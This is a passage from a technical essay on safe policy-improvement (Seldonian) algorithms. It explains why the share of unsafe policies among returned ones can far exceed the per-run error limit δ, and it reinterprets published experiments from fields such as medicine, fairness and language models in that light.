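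The results are similar when candidate quality varies continuously. If the safety margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 standard error and a standard deviation of 1 standard error, 84% of candidates are unsafe, by an average of 1.3 standard errors. About 3% of runs return a policy, and 21% of the returned policies are unsafe, by an average of only 0.4 standard errors. Two thirds of these unsafe policies are within half a standard error of the threshold, and 93% are within one. With a standard error of 0.025, their average true performance is about 0.59, compared with the required 0.60.

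The average α in this model is 0.8%, well below δ, because most unsafe candidates are far from the threshold. This keeps the rate down to 21%. If all the unsafe candidates were borderline and all the safe ones were safe by one standard error, the same b would give a rate of about 50%.

A violation that is small when measured in standard errors can still be large in practice. With 25 test records instead of 400, the standard error is 0.1, so a shortfall of 0.4 standard errors is a shortfall of 0.04, which means a true performance of 0.56. Whether a shortfall of that size matters depends on what the performance measures.

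The test results barely distinguish unsafe returned policies from safe ones. A borderline unsafe candidate needs a lucky estimate to pass, and its passing estimates average 2.06 standard errors above the threshold, compared with 2.25 for a candidate that is safe by one standard error. In the example, these averages correspond to estimated performances of 0.652 and 0.656, which are nearly equal and both higher than the true values of 0.600 and 0.625.

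### Conservative bounds

In the normal model, a candidate just below the threshold passes with probability δ. With real lower bounds, it can pass much less often. Thomas and colleagues tested this in 2015 on samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns. They computed 95% lower bounds on the mean from 20 to 2,000 values and counted how often, over 100,000 trials, the bound was above the true mean. A borderline unsafe candidate passes exactly when this happens, so the frequency estimates α for such a candidate.

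The concentration inequality produced no errors. The t-test's error rate was well below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. The t-test's error rate was low for small samples because the distribution has a long tail. A sample without extreme values has a low average. Extreme values raise the average, but they also raise the standard deviation, which pushes the lower bound back down.

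A cautious bound also rejects safe candidates. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues name for the safety test in their 2019 framework, gives

lower bound = average − range × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where the range is the difference between the largest and smallest possible weighted returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds 2, the range is 2. With 400 test records, the bound is then 0.122 below the average, three times as far as with the t-test. In the normal model, which is only rough this far into the tails, a borderline unsafe candidate passes about once in two million runs. A candidate that is safe by one standard error passes about once in 20,000, and even one that is safe by three standard errors passes only 3% of the time.

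For the hospitals with b = 0.9, this lowers the failure rate among returned policies from 63% to about 8%. But the algorithm would return only one policy in about 190,000 runs.

Other methods are calibrated, which means they are designed to have an error rate close to δ. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) presents two and reports that they find policies better than the baseline more often than existing methods do. Moving from a cautious bound to a calibrated one raises both α and β, so the algorithm returns more policies. In the normal model α rises by the larger factor, so for the same candidates, a larger share of the returned policies are unsafe.

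The failure rate per run is the product bα, so a low rate doesn't show whether the candidates are good or the test is strict. For example, Thomas and colleagues ran a version of their 2015 algorithm that repeats the procedure as new records arrive. It made no errors in two of the three test problems, and fewer than 0.6% of its decisions were errors in the third, Mountain Car, where the limit δ was 5%.

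### How importance sampling can make the test harmful

In the normal model, every safe candidate passes at least 5% of the time and every unsafe candidate passes less than 5% of the time, even if their standard errors differ. Noise can reduce the power towards δ but not below it, so the failure rate among returned policies cannot exceed b.

Importance sampling can break this condition, because its estimates are far from normal for policies that differ a lot from the baseline. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, note that the variance can be very large for a policy that often chooses actions the baseline did not explore. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance also grows exponentially with the number of decisions,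 at a rate that depends on the distance between the two policies. The estimate is right on average, but it converges to zero almost surely as the number of decisions grows. So when there are many decisions, nearly every data set gives an estimate that is much too low, and a few give enormous estimates that make up the difference.

Suppose each record contains ten decisions between treatments A and B, and the baseline chooses each with equal probability. Always giving A would produce the best possible return, 1, on every record. The threshold is 0.60, so this policy is very safe. But a record provides evidence about it only if the baseline chose A all ten times, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Such a record gets a weight of 1,024, and all others get zero.

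With 400 test records, there is a 68% chance that no record matches, which makes the estimate zero. One match gives an estimate of 2.56, far above the true value, but the standard error is also 2.56, so the lower bound is negative and the candidate fails. The candidate passes the t-test only if at least four records match, which happens in 0.07% of data sets.

By contrast, an unsafe candidate that is almost identical to the baseline and just below the threshold passes 5% of the time, because its weights are all close to 1 and its estimate is roughly normal. If half of 1,000 hospitals have the first candidate and half have this one, the algorithm returns about 25 unsafe policies and, on average, less than one safe one. Almost 99% of the returned policies are unsafe, even though only 50% of the candidates are. The failure rate per run is 2.5%, well within the guarantee.

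Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, give an example in which the noise hides an even larger difference. Half of the records contain 2 decisions and half contain 80. One policy does well only on the short records and has an expected return of about 1.4. The other does well only on the long records and has an expected return of about 40. Over 100 simulations, the median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second. With a threshold of 1.5, the second policy is safe by a wide margin, but its estimated return is typically close to zero.

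The same noise can affect the search for candidates and so raise b. The 2015 algorithm scores policies with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. This reduces variance but introduces bias. Doroudi and colleagues compared two policies in a chain of ten states, where one move gives a small immediate reward and the other leads slowly to a much larger one. The baseline chose between the moves at random. With 1,000 records, weighted importance sampling scored the short-sighted policy higher about 95% of the time, and ordinary importance sampling did so about 60% of the time, even though that policy is clearly worse.

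Doroudi and colleagues call a selection method fair if, whenever it outputs a policy, the best policy is at least as likely to be chosen as any other. Their definition of safety limits the failure rate across all runs, including those that output nothing. They point out that a safe method that rarely outputs a policy can therefore output a worse policy more often than the best one. Their sufficient condition for fairness depends on the largest possible weight, which can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In practice, the condition therefore covers only policies close to the baseline.

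The 2015 algorithm can reduce the problem by mixing candidates with the baseline, which keeps the weights moderate, and by avoiding policies with a low predicted lower bound. Ryu and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, to avoid bad policies that look good only because their estimates are noisy. However, the search will then usually miss an excellent policy that is far from the baseline. If the only safe policies are far from the baseline, most candidates will be unsafe policies close to it.

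### What b is a frequency over

For a single environment, each training set leads to one candidate, and b is the fraction of training sets whose candidate is unsafe. The value of b depends on the environment, the threshold, the search and the amount of data. If every policy is unsafe, b is 1 no matter how good the search is.

In the 1,000-hospital example, b is a frequency across all the hospitals, with a value of 0.9. Each hospital has its own patients and baseline, so each also has its own b. The guarantee holds at every hospital, and therefore for the group, but the group's failure rate among returned policies can't be assumed to hold at any single hospital.

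Suppose that at 500 hospitals every candidate is just below the threshold, and at another 500 every candidate is safe by two standard errors. The first group returns 25 policies, all unsafe, and the second returns 319, all safe, so 7% of the 344 returned policies are unsafe. This rate doesn't apply to any individual hospital. If each hospital repeated the procedure many times with new data, 100% of the returned policies would be unsafe at hospitals in the first group and 0% at hospitals in the second.

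The 7% figure applies if you pick one of the 344 policies at random and know nothing else about it. If you know that a hospital already has an excellent baseline, the right value of b is the one for similar hospitals.

### The same formula for research findings

The formula is well known in statistics. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used it to calculate how many statistically significant findings are true, and credits earlier work for the result. His version is

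share of significant findings that are true = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested. His β is the probability of missing a true effect, so the power is his 1 − β, which is written β in the rest of this section. A true hypothesis corresponds to a safe candidate, so R = (1 − b)/b. With these substitutions, the failure rate among returned policies is one minus his share.

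A significant finding is more likely true than false if power × R is greater than α. For the hospitals with b = 0.9, R is 1/9 and the power is 0.26, which gives a product of 0.029. This is below the α of 0.05, so most of the returned policies are unsafe.

Ioannidis gives the example of a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, when only about ten are truly linked to it. With a power of 60% and α = 0.05, a significant result makes a link about 12 times as likely (0.60/0.05 = 12). This raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000, so about 99.9% of the significant findings are false.

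He also adds a term for bias, the share of analyses that should have found nothing but that researchers still report as findings. Reusing test data has the same effect here. *Advanced Topics* warns that after NSF, the next run must use entirely new data in its safety test. Suppose a tenth of the hospitals whose candidate failed instead keep trying policies on the old test data until one of similar quality passes. With b = 0.9, the number of unsafe policies returned rises from 45 to about 131, and the number of safe ones from 26 to about 33. The failure rate among returned policies rises from 63% to 80%, and the failure rate per run rises to 13%, which breaks the guarantee.

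One criticism of Ioannidis's model is that it sorts hypotheses into two classes, as if all true effects were the same size and all others were zero. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated effects of every size and counted an effect as true if it exceeded a set minimum. For a well-powered clinical trial with even prior odds and little bias, the share of true findings was 85% in the two-class version and 76% when the effects followed a single normal distribution. Many of the false findings came from effects just below the minimum.

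This problem affects safety tests less. In the simulations, the significance test compares an effect with zero, so an effect just below the minimum can have a good chance of passing. A safety test compares the candidate with the safety threshold itself, so an unsafe candidate's probability of passing is at most δ. A spread of candidates can then lower the failure rate, as it did in the smooth example above.

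In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* that he had not assumed all significant p-values are close to 0.05, and that his equations work for any significance level.

The formula is limited because it accounts for whether a candidate passed but not by how much. In the 1,000-hospital example with b = 0.9, a policy that barely passed, with an estimate of 0.641, has a 74% chance of being unsafe. That chance falls to 42% at an estimate of 0.675 and 21% at 0.70. The formula's 63% is the average over all 71 returned policies.

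## Estimating the rate from experiments and repeated runs

The formula requires b, α and β, which nobody knows outside a simulation. Repeated runs can measure the failure rate among returned policies directly. An evaluator runs the algorithm on many data sets, counts the policies it returns, and checks how many are unsafe. Many published evaluations include both counts, but few include the fraction of returned policies that are unsafe.

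### Reading a published evaluation

UMass Amherst's online tutorial *Plotting* warns that a single run that returns a solution reveals little about an algorithm. Repeating the run many times with different amounts of data shows how often the algorithm returns a solution and how often it behaves undesirably. Dividing the second number by the first gives the failure rate among returned policies.

Both numbers must come from the same data size. Suppose an evaluation has 250 runs at each of three sizes, with these results:

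| Records per run | Policies returned | Unsafe policies | Failure rate per run | Failure rate among returned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 125 | 5 | 2% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The failure rate per run is well below the limit of δ = 0.05 at all three dataset sizes. Across the three sizes combined, 10 of the 385 returned policies are unsafe, or 2.6%, but the rate that matters to someone with 100 records is 30%.

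A published failure rate may be a share of all runs or a share of the returned solutions, and a reader has to check which before dividing it by the return probability. The documentation of the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for building and testing these algorithms, recommends plotting performance, solution rate (the return probability) and failure rate. It defines the failure rate as the probability that a solution is not safe "despite the SA returning a solution it determined to be safe", where SA stands for Seldonian algorithm. This definition could mean either share. If the rate is already a share of the returned solutions, dividing it by the return probability would make it too high.

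The curves sometimes show whether a reported failure rate is per run or among returned policies. A per-run failure rate cannot exceed the probability of returning a policy at the same data size, so a failure curve that rises above the return-probability curve must show the rate among returned policies. If no run returns a policy at some data size, the per-run rate is zero there, but the rate among returned policies is undefined and its curve should have a gap.

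The evaluator also needs an accurate way to tell whether a returned policy is unsafe, usually a simulator or a large set of extra data. Most unsafe policies that pass a safety test are close to the threshold, so a rough check will misclassify many of them. A check that uses 100 times as many records as the safety test, with the same noise per record, has a tenth of the test's standard error.

### What zero failures prove

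Many evaluations report no failures at all. How much this proves depends on how many policies the algorithm returned. If the true failure rate among returned policies is q, then k independently returned policies are all safe with probability (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper limit is the value of q for which this probability is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k

| Returned policies, none unsafe | 95% upper limit on the failure rate among returned policies |
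|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Runs that end in NSF give no information about whether the policies returned by other runs are safe. If 40 runs all return safe policies, the upper limit on the share of returned policies that are unsafe is 7.2%. If 1,000 runs return 40 safe policies and 960 NSFs, that limit is still 7.2%. The 960 extra runs do lower the upper limit on the failure rate per run, from 7.2% to 0.3%, so an evaluation with many NSFs can look far more reassuring than it is.

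A single failure raises the limit considerably. With one unsafe policy among 40, it is 11%, and with one among 200, it is 2.4%.

An evaluator needs at least 59 returned policies, all of them safe, to show that at most 5% of returned policies are unsafe. If a tenth of runs return a policy, this takes about 590 runs.

### The 2015 and 2019 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the version of the 2015 algorithm that repeats its procedure as new records arrive. They averaged its performance curves over 100 trials on Mountain Car, 100 on a gridworld (a small grid of squares that the policy has to cross) and 10 on a digital marketing problem. The error rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on the other two problems. They describe this rate as the probability that a policy was "incorrectly declared safe", but do not say what they divided the errors by.

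If each version of the algorithm had 100 trials, an error in one trial would give a rate of 1%. A rate between zero and 0.6% therefore needs a larger denominator, which could be all the safety tests or only the policies declared safe and returned. The Mountain Car curves extend to 900 records, with a test after every 50, so each version had about 1,800 tests across its 100 trials. Ten errors would be 0.56% of these tests. If 200 of the tests returned a policy, the same ten errors would be 5% of the returned policies. If the denominator was already the returned policies, the failure rate among them was below 0.6%.

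These tests were also not independent. The version in the experiments reused its old test records in later tests, although those records had influenced which policies it tried next. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small, but their formal guarantee covers this version only until the first change of policy, and only with the concentration inequality. The marketing result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten trials. If each trial contributed one independent policy, zero errors would leave an upper limit of 26% on the error rate.

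For the version that runs only once, they plotted the average performance over 100 trials at each of four data sizes. This average can't be converted into a return probability, because different return probabilities can produce the same average. With 200 records, the t-test and bootstrap versions averaged about 0.6. If the initial policy scores 0.2, half of the trials may have returned a policy that scores 1, or all of them may have returned one that scores 0.6. The return probability is clear only for the concentration-inequality version with 50 records, where no trial changed the policy, so there were no returned policies to learn from.

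The 2019 experiments are easier to interpret because, for each definition of fairness, they plot the probability of returning a solution next to the probability of violating the constraint. Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials, training classifiers to predict from entrance exam scores whether a student's grade point average would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms kept the probability of unfair behaviour within the 5% limit under all five. The standard algorithms always returned a classifier, so their violation rates are already the rates among returned classifiers.

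For the Seldonian algorithms, dividing the violation rate by the return rate matters most at the left of the plots, where data are scarce and few trials return a classifier. If 25 of the 250 trials returned a classifier and 5 of those classifiers were unfair, the violation curve would be at 2%, below the 5% line, but 20% of the returned classifiers would be unfair. One unfair classifier among the 25 would raise the curve by only 0.4 percentage points, which is hard to see on a scale that runs to 100%.

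In the insulin experiment, none of the 200 trials changed the treatment in a way that made low blood sugar more common. The comparison algorithm without a safety test often made such changes. The strength of this evidence depends on how many trials changed the policy, which is plotted separately. If all 200 trials at a given data size changed the policy, the failure rate among changed policies is at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. If only 40 did, the limit is 7.2%, and if none did, the result provides no evidence about changed policies.

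In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) presented RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for problems with one decision per case. They tested it on three applications, including a tutoring system for which they ran a user study. Their theorem limits the probability that RobinHood returns an unfair solution, so it too concerns all runs, including those that end in NSF. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) later criticised RobinHood as hard to scale to large data sets with many variables, partly because of its high-probability guarantee. If this difficulty makes NSFs more frequent, a low failure rate on such data would need to be reported with the probability that RobinHood returns a solution.

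### Newer experiments

In the language-model trials of Chittepu and colleagues, all 30 candidates passed and none was unsafe, so the upper limit on the failure rate among returned models is 9.5%, just below their δ of 10%. They also report a standard deviation of 0, but it would be 0 after any number of trials without a failure, so it doesn't show how certain the estimate is. "Unsafe" here means that a trained cost model assigns the responses too high an average cost, so the result doesn't measure errors in the cost model.

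Chittepu and colleagues' second experiment had one trial at each of five harm thresholds. The Seldonian algorithm's model was safe every time, while the model from Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no safety test, was unsafe at the two strictest thresholds. Even if all five trials had used the same threshold, the upper limit on the Seldonian algorithm's failure rate would be 45%. They note that single trials are not enough to establish Safe RLHF's failure rate.

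*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger evaluation. It introduces THEIA, an algorithm that trains classifiers while limiting the harm that results when people act on the predictions. In one experiment, the classifier predicts whether young people leaving foster care will find full-time work, and the constraints require that the new classifier's effects are no worse than the old one's for either of two racial groups. Each constraint has δ = 0.1. Weber and colleagues define the failure rate as the probability that an algorithm returns a solution that violates a constraint, so it is a rate per run.

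In 500 trials, no classifier that THEIA returned violated either constraint. With an eighth of the available data, about 90% of trials returned a classifier, and zero failures among those 450 or so classifiers gives an upper limit of 0.7% on the failure rate, far below what the guarantee allows. Zero failures is weaker evidence at smaller data sizes, where THEIA returned fewer classifiers. It began to return them with about 3% of the data. If 2% of trials returned a classifier at some size, there would be only ten classifiers, and the upper limit would be 26%. Weber and colleagues also varied how strongly the predictions affect people's lives. They found no failures at any setting, but THEIA returned fewer classifiers when the effect was weak, so the evidence is weaker there too.

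A failure rate computed over all runs can be misleading, as one comparison with THEIA shows. The comparison included older Seldonian algorithms that enforce standard fairness definitions but do not limit later effects. These algorithms often returned classifiers with less data than THEIA needed, but the classifiers did not satisfy both constraints. Every classifier such an algorithm returns is a failure, so its probability of violating at least one constraint equals its probability of returning a classifier, and it appears safest when it returns classifiers least often. If it returns a classifier in 3% of runs, its failure rate per run is 3%, even though every classifier it returns is unsafe.

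*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Its algorithm tests each of a few ready-made policies, with δ divided by the number of policies, and returns the passing policy with the highest estimated return. The paper plots the probability of returning a policy alongside the probability of returning an unreliable one for three problems.

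The first is Chain World, in which three agents must choose the same action to advance, and δ is 0.15. Each of three behaviour policies generated 20 data sets, giving 60 runs per data size. With 20 episodes of data, the t-test version returned a policy in about 15 of the 60 runs, and none was unreliable. But with 15 policies, the upper limit on the unreliable rate is 18%, which is above δ. Without a safety test, between 10% and 25% of the chosen policies were unreliable, depending on the data size. At a rate of 10%, 15 policies would all be reliable 21% of the time by chance, so this result can't show that the test helped. A version with a less efficient estimator also never returned an unreliable policy, but Zorzi and colleagues point out that it achieved this trivially, by rarely returning a policy at all.

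The second problem is a two-player version of blackjack, with δ = 0.05 and 80 runs per data size. The algorithm needed about 5,000 episodes before it began to return policies regularly, but the t-test version occasionally returned a bad policy at very small data sizes. A failure rate per run is most misleading at these sizes because few runs return a policy. If 2 of the 80 runs returned a policy and both policies were bad, the failure rate would be 2.5% per run, half of δ, but 100% among returned policies. This is plausible here because Zorzi and colleagues set the threshold so that only one of the candidate policies met it.

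The third problem, a foraging game, used the same δ and 30 runs per data size. With the t-test and 10,000 episodes, about three quarters of the runs returned a policy, and none of those policies was bad.

The following table compares the cases for which both counts are available. None of them had any unsafe policies.

| Experiment | δ | Runs | Policies returned | 95% upper limit on the failure rate among returned policies |
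|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 1,000 training prompts | 0.1 | 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Foster care, an eighth of the data | 0.1 for each of two constraints | 500 | about 450 | 0.7% |
| Chain World, 20 episodes | 0.15 | 60 | about 15 | 18% |
| Foraging, 10,000 episodes | 0.05 | 30 | about 22 | 13% |

### An evaluation that counts only returned policies

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) reports the failure rate among changed policies directly. The algorithm, also called SNPL, decides which users of an app should get text messages, aiming to keep more users without raising costs too much. It uses all the data both to choose and to test a policy, and adds random noise to the choice so that the choice depends only slightly on any one record. The paper compares it with splitting the data, as the 2015 algorithm does, and with a correction for testing all 2,949 candidate policies. The permitted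 error level, which corresponds to δ, was 0.1.

They call their measure "type I error" and calculate it only over runs in which the returned policy differs from the baseline. As written, their definition counts policies that satisfy the constraints, but judging from how they use the number, they must mean policies that violate them. A type I error rate is normally the chance that an unsafe candidate passes the test, which is α in the formula. Their measure is the share of passing policies that are unsafe, so it needs no further division.

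In 300 simulations at each data size, SNPL and the correction for multiple tests returned no unsafe policies. Under data splitting with an approximate test, fewer than 10% of new policies were unsafe when there were more than 500 records. With 500 or fewer, as many as 44% were unsafe when three quarters of the data was used to choose the policy.

Cho and colleagues attribute this to the approximate test, which is reliable only for large samples. That may be right, but a rate of 0.44 among returned policies isn't enough to show that the test exceeded its permitted error level. If fewer than 23% of the runs returned a new policy, the failure rate per run would be below about 10% (0.44 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10), which a valid test could produce. The rates below 0.1 at larger sample sizes are better than a per-run guarantee requires.

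With 12,000 records and bounds that hold for any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of simulations, and the best alternative did so in 34%. No method returned an unsafe policy. SNPL returned about 298 policies, which puts an upper limit of 1.0% on the rate at which its returned policies are unsafe. The alternatives returned at most 102 each, so their upper limits are 2.9% or more.

### A bound that needs only the return probability

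Checking whether a returned policy is unsafe requires a simulator or a lot of extra data. An evaluator without either can still bound the failure rate among returned policies by using δ and a count of how many runs return a policy.

Suppose that 240 of 400 independent runs return a policy. The estimated return probability is 0.60, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 0.0245. The 95% lower limit is 0.60 − 1.645 × 0.0245, or about 0.56. With δ = 0.05,

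failure rate among returned policies ≤ 0.05 / 0.56, or about 9%

This calculation requires a safety test whose actual error rate is at most δ, and runs that all use the same algorithm, environment and amount of data. It doesn't require prior probabilities for environments or candidates. The 95% refers to the estimate of the return probability, so the lower limit on that probability will be too high in up to 5% of such sets of 400 runs.

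The next table gives the bound for other counts, using exact limits where the normal approximation is poor.

| Runs | Policies returned | 95% lower limit on the return probability | Bound on the failure rate among returned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 400 | 240 | 0.56 | 9% |
| 400 | 40 | 0.077 | 65% |

A single run that returned a policy gives no useful bound on how often returned policies are unsafe. An algorithm that returns a policy with probability 5% would produce this result one time in 20, and every policy it returns may be unsafe.

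Checking the policies usually gives a much lower upper limit. If all 240 policies in the example were safe, the limit would be 1.2% instead of 9%. In the foster care experiment, a violation of either constraint may occur in up to 20% of runs, and the return probability was at least about 0.88, so the limit without checking is 23%. Weber and colleagues checked 450 classifiers, which lowers the limit to 0.7%. For the language models, the limit is almost the same without checking (11%) as with it (9.5%), because there were only 30 trials.

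### Resampling a single data set

Most users have one data set and cannot collect 400. A common substitute is the bootstrap, in which they draw many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and run the algorithm on each. The share of these runs that return a policy is an imperfect estimate of the return probability, because chance features of the original data carry over into the new data sets.

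Suppose the only candidate is a policy just below the safety threshold. Under the normal model, 5% of runs on fresh data would return it, and every returned policy would be unsafe. In a data set where it passes, its average on the test records is at least 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. The resampled averages scatter around this inflated average rather than the true performance, so at least half of them also pass, and about 65% do on average. Dividing δ = 0.05 by 0.65 gives a bound of about 8% on the failure rate among returned policies, but the true rate is 100%.

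Drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 100 makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The problem is worst when someone runs the bootstrap because the algorithm has just returned a policy, since that selects data sets that happen to favor the policy. Averaged over all data sets, including those on which the candidate fails, the bootstrap still gives this policy a return probability of 12% instead of 5%. For a policy that is safe by three standard errors, it gives 83% instead of 91%.

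Resampling with replacement can also put copies of the same record in both the training set and the test set. If the resample is as large as the original and a fifth of it is used for training, about 18% of the test records also appear in the training set. Splitting the original data first and resampling each part separately prevents this overlap, but doesn't correct for original data that is unrepresentative by chance.

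The bootstrap works much better when each resample is small compared with the original data, because the original data's own sampling error is then small relative to the noise in each run. For resamples of n records from a pool of N, the ratio of the two is about √(n/N). Cho and colleagues drew their simulated data sets from about 13,000 records. At 250 records per data set the ratio is 14%, so the pool is a good stand-in for the wider population. At 12,000 records it is 96%. The comparison of methods at that size is still fair, because all of them were tested on the same simulated population. But SNPL's return probability of 99.3% applies to a population exactly like those 13,000 records, and the company's wider user population may differ. Chittepu and colleagues also used bootstrap samples, of 1,000 prompts each. If these came from a pool as large as the 72,000 prompts in their second experiment,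 the ratio is about 12%.

A user with plenty of data can avoid resampling by splitting the data into separate sets. For example, 4,000 records can be split into eight sets of 500 for eight independent runs. If all eight return a policy, the return probability has a lower limit of 0.69, and with δ = 0.05 the failure rate among returned policies is at most about 7%. This bound applies to runs on 500 records, not to one run on all 4,000.

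### When conditions change after the run

All of these estimates assume that conditions stay the same after the policy is evaluated. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, measured how often algorithms return unsafe solutions before and after conditions change. In one set of experiments, the constraint limited discrimination by sex, and the racial mix of the students changed after deployment. Standard Seldonian algorithms no longer met their guarantee after the change. Giguere's algorithms, which allow for a specified range of changes in advance, still met theirs, but they generally needed more data and were less accurate.

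Such a change doesn't affect the return probability, because the algorithm has already decided whether to return a policy. It changes only how many of the returned policies are unsafe. Suppose 250 of 500 runs return a policy, and 5 of these policies are unsafe under the original conditions. The failure rate is then 2% among returned policies and 1% per run. If 50 of the same 250 policies are unsafe under the new conditions, these rates rise to 20% and 10%.

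## Deciding which of the two rates a decision needs

In the 1,000-hospital example where nine in ten candidates are unsafe, 4.5% of runs return an unsafe policy, but 63% of the returned policies are unsafe. The 4.5% rate matters when deciding whether to adopt the algorithm, and the 63% rate when deciding whether to use a policy it has already returned.

### When the failure rate per run is the right number

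Suppose a health authority has to decide whether to let 1,000 hospitals each run the algorithm once and adopt whatever it returns. If the authority is content with the baseline policies, a run that ends in NSF does no harm. With δ = 0.05, the expected number of hospitals that adopt an unsafe policy is then at most 50, however good or bad their candidates are.

A limit on the failure rate among returned policies would be less informative about total harm. If that rate is 5% and all 1,000 hospitals get a policy, 50 of them get an unsafe one. If the rate is 63% but only 71 hospitals get a policy, 45 of them get an unsafe one.

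In 2015, Thomas and colleagues had a similar decision in mind. They recommended setting the threshold to the baseline's estimated performance to convince a user to let a learning algorithm tune a policy that has so far been fixed.

Another advantage of the failure rate per run is that a designer can limit it in advance. Thomas and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper that the Seldonian constraint determines which algorithms are acceptable, not which solutions are. The designer has to satisfy it before anyone applies the algorithm, and the user needs no prior. A designer can't limit the failure rate among returned policies this way, because no algorithm that ever returns a policy can meet such a limit in every environment.

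The guarantee is useful even when no predictor can satisfy the user's constraints. The 2019 supplement has an example in which no predictor can meet two definitions of fairness at once, so a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability. If the user combines both definitions into one constraint with δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs return NSF, and any predictor returned in the remaining runs is unfair.

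### The objection to constraining belief in each policy

Someone who holds a particular policy might prefer a constraint on how strongly the data support that policy's safety. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues considered and rejected an algorithm of this kind, which would find all policies for which the belief that they are safe, given the data, is at least 1 − δ, and return the best of them. They discuss measuring belief by the likelihood (the probability of the data if the policy is safe), by one minus the probability of the data if the policy is unsafe, or with concentration inequalities.

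They object that the set of acceptable policies would depend on the data and so be random, while a designer's goals are not. Their more serious objection is that the algorithm could return an unsafe policy with probability up to

min(1, δ|Θ|)

where |Θ| is the number of policies. This is the multiple-comparisons problem again, with each policy adding up to δ. With 12 policies and δ = 0.05, the limit is 60%.

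This is a good argument against judging each policy separately, but not against using the failure rate among returned policies, which also describes the whole algorithm. That rate covers whatever policies the search returns, so it already includes any errors that come from searching many policies. The failure rate per run, u, is the rate among returned policies multiplied by the return probability, so it can't exceed the rate among returned policies. If the errors add up to a failure rate per run of 60%, the rate among returned policies is at least 60%. Keeping the rate among returned policies below 5% would also keep the failure rate per run below 5%.

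The objection about randomness doesn't apply either, because whether an algorithm meets the limit depends on the environment, not on which data set it receives.

The objection also doesn't apply to some measures of belief. Suppose the user has a correct prior over environments and uses all the data to calculate each policy's probability of being unsafe. If the algorithm returns only policies for which this probability is at most 5%, then at most 5% of returned policies are unsafe, averaged over the prior. This holds whether the algorithm chooses among two policies or two million, because its choice depends only on the data, which the probabilities already take into account. If the prior is wrong, more than 5% of returned policies may be unsafe. Limiting this rate is therefore difficult because a correct prior requires knowledge from outside the data, not because there are many policies.

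### Who needs the failure rate among returned policies

A hospital that has received a policy is one of the 71 hospitals that did, and the NSF results at the other 929 do not make that policy any safer for the hospital or for a patient whose insulin doses depend on it.

Which rate an insurer needs depends on whether it charges for each returned policy or for each run of the algorithm. Suppose it pays $100,000 whenever a hospital's new policy turns out to be unsafe. If it mistakes δ for the probability that a returned policy leads to a claim, and charges each of the 71 hospitals that received one $5,000, it collects $355,000 and pays out about $4.5 million. To break even, it would have to charge about $63,000 per policy. If it instead charges all 1,000 hospitals $5,000 per run, it collects $5 million, which covers the expected claims however bad the candidate policies are.

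Drug regulators have the same problem. A 5% significance level limits the chance that an ineffective drug passes a trial, but doctors and patients need to know what share of approved drugs are ineffective. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) derives an upper bound on this share, the Bayes false discovery rate. It applies the analysis to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval policies, using estimates of trial costs, drug profits and companies' attitudes to risk.

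Profits matter because they affect which drugs companies test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) assumes that a company knows the quality of its own product, and warns that companies may be able to exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug is a placebo. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, a 5% chance of approval is worth $5 million. The company would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial.

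If approval were worth $1 billion, however, the same trial would bring an average profit of $40 million, so companies would have a reason to test many placebos. Each trial would still have an error rate of 5%, but the number of ineffective drugs on the market would grow with the number of trials. A limit on the failure rate per run therefore limits total harm only if something also limits the number of runs. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies this conflict of interest for adaptive experiments, in a setting where the regulator decides how widely a company may market a treatment.

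### Comparing harm with benefit

To decide whether to deploy a policy, its holder also needs to know what is at stake. Let the benefit be the gain from replacing the baseline with a safe policy, and the loss be the harm from replacing it with an unsafe one. If the policy is unsafe with probability p, deploying it is better than keeping the baseline when (1 − p) × benefit is greater than p × loss. Rearranged, the rule is to deploy if

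p / (1 − p) < benefit / loss

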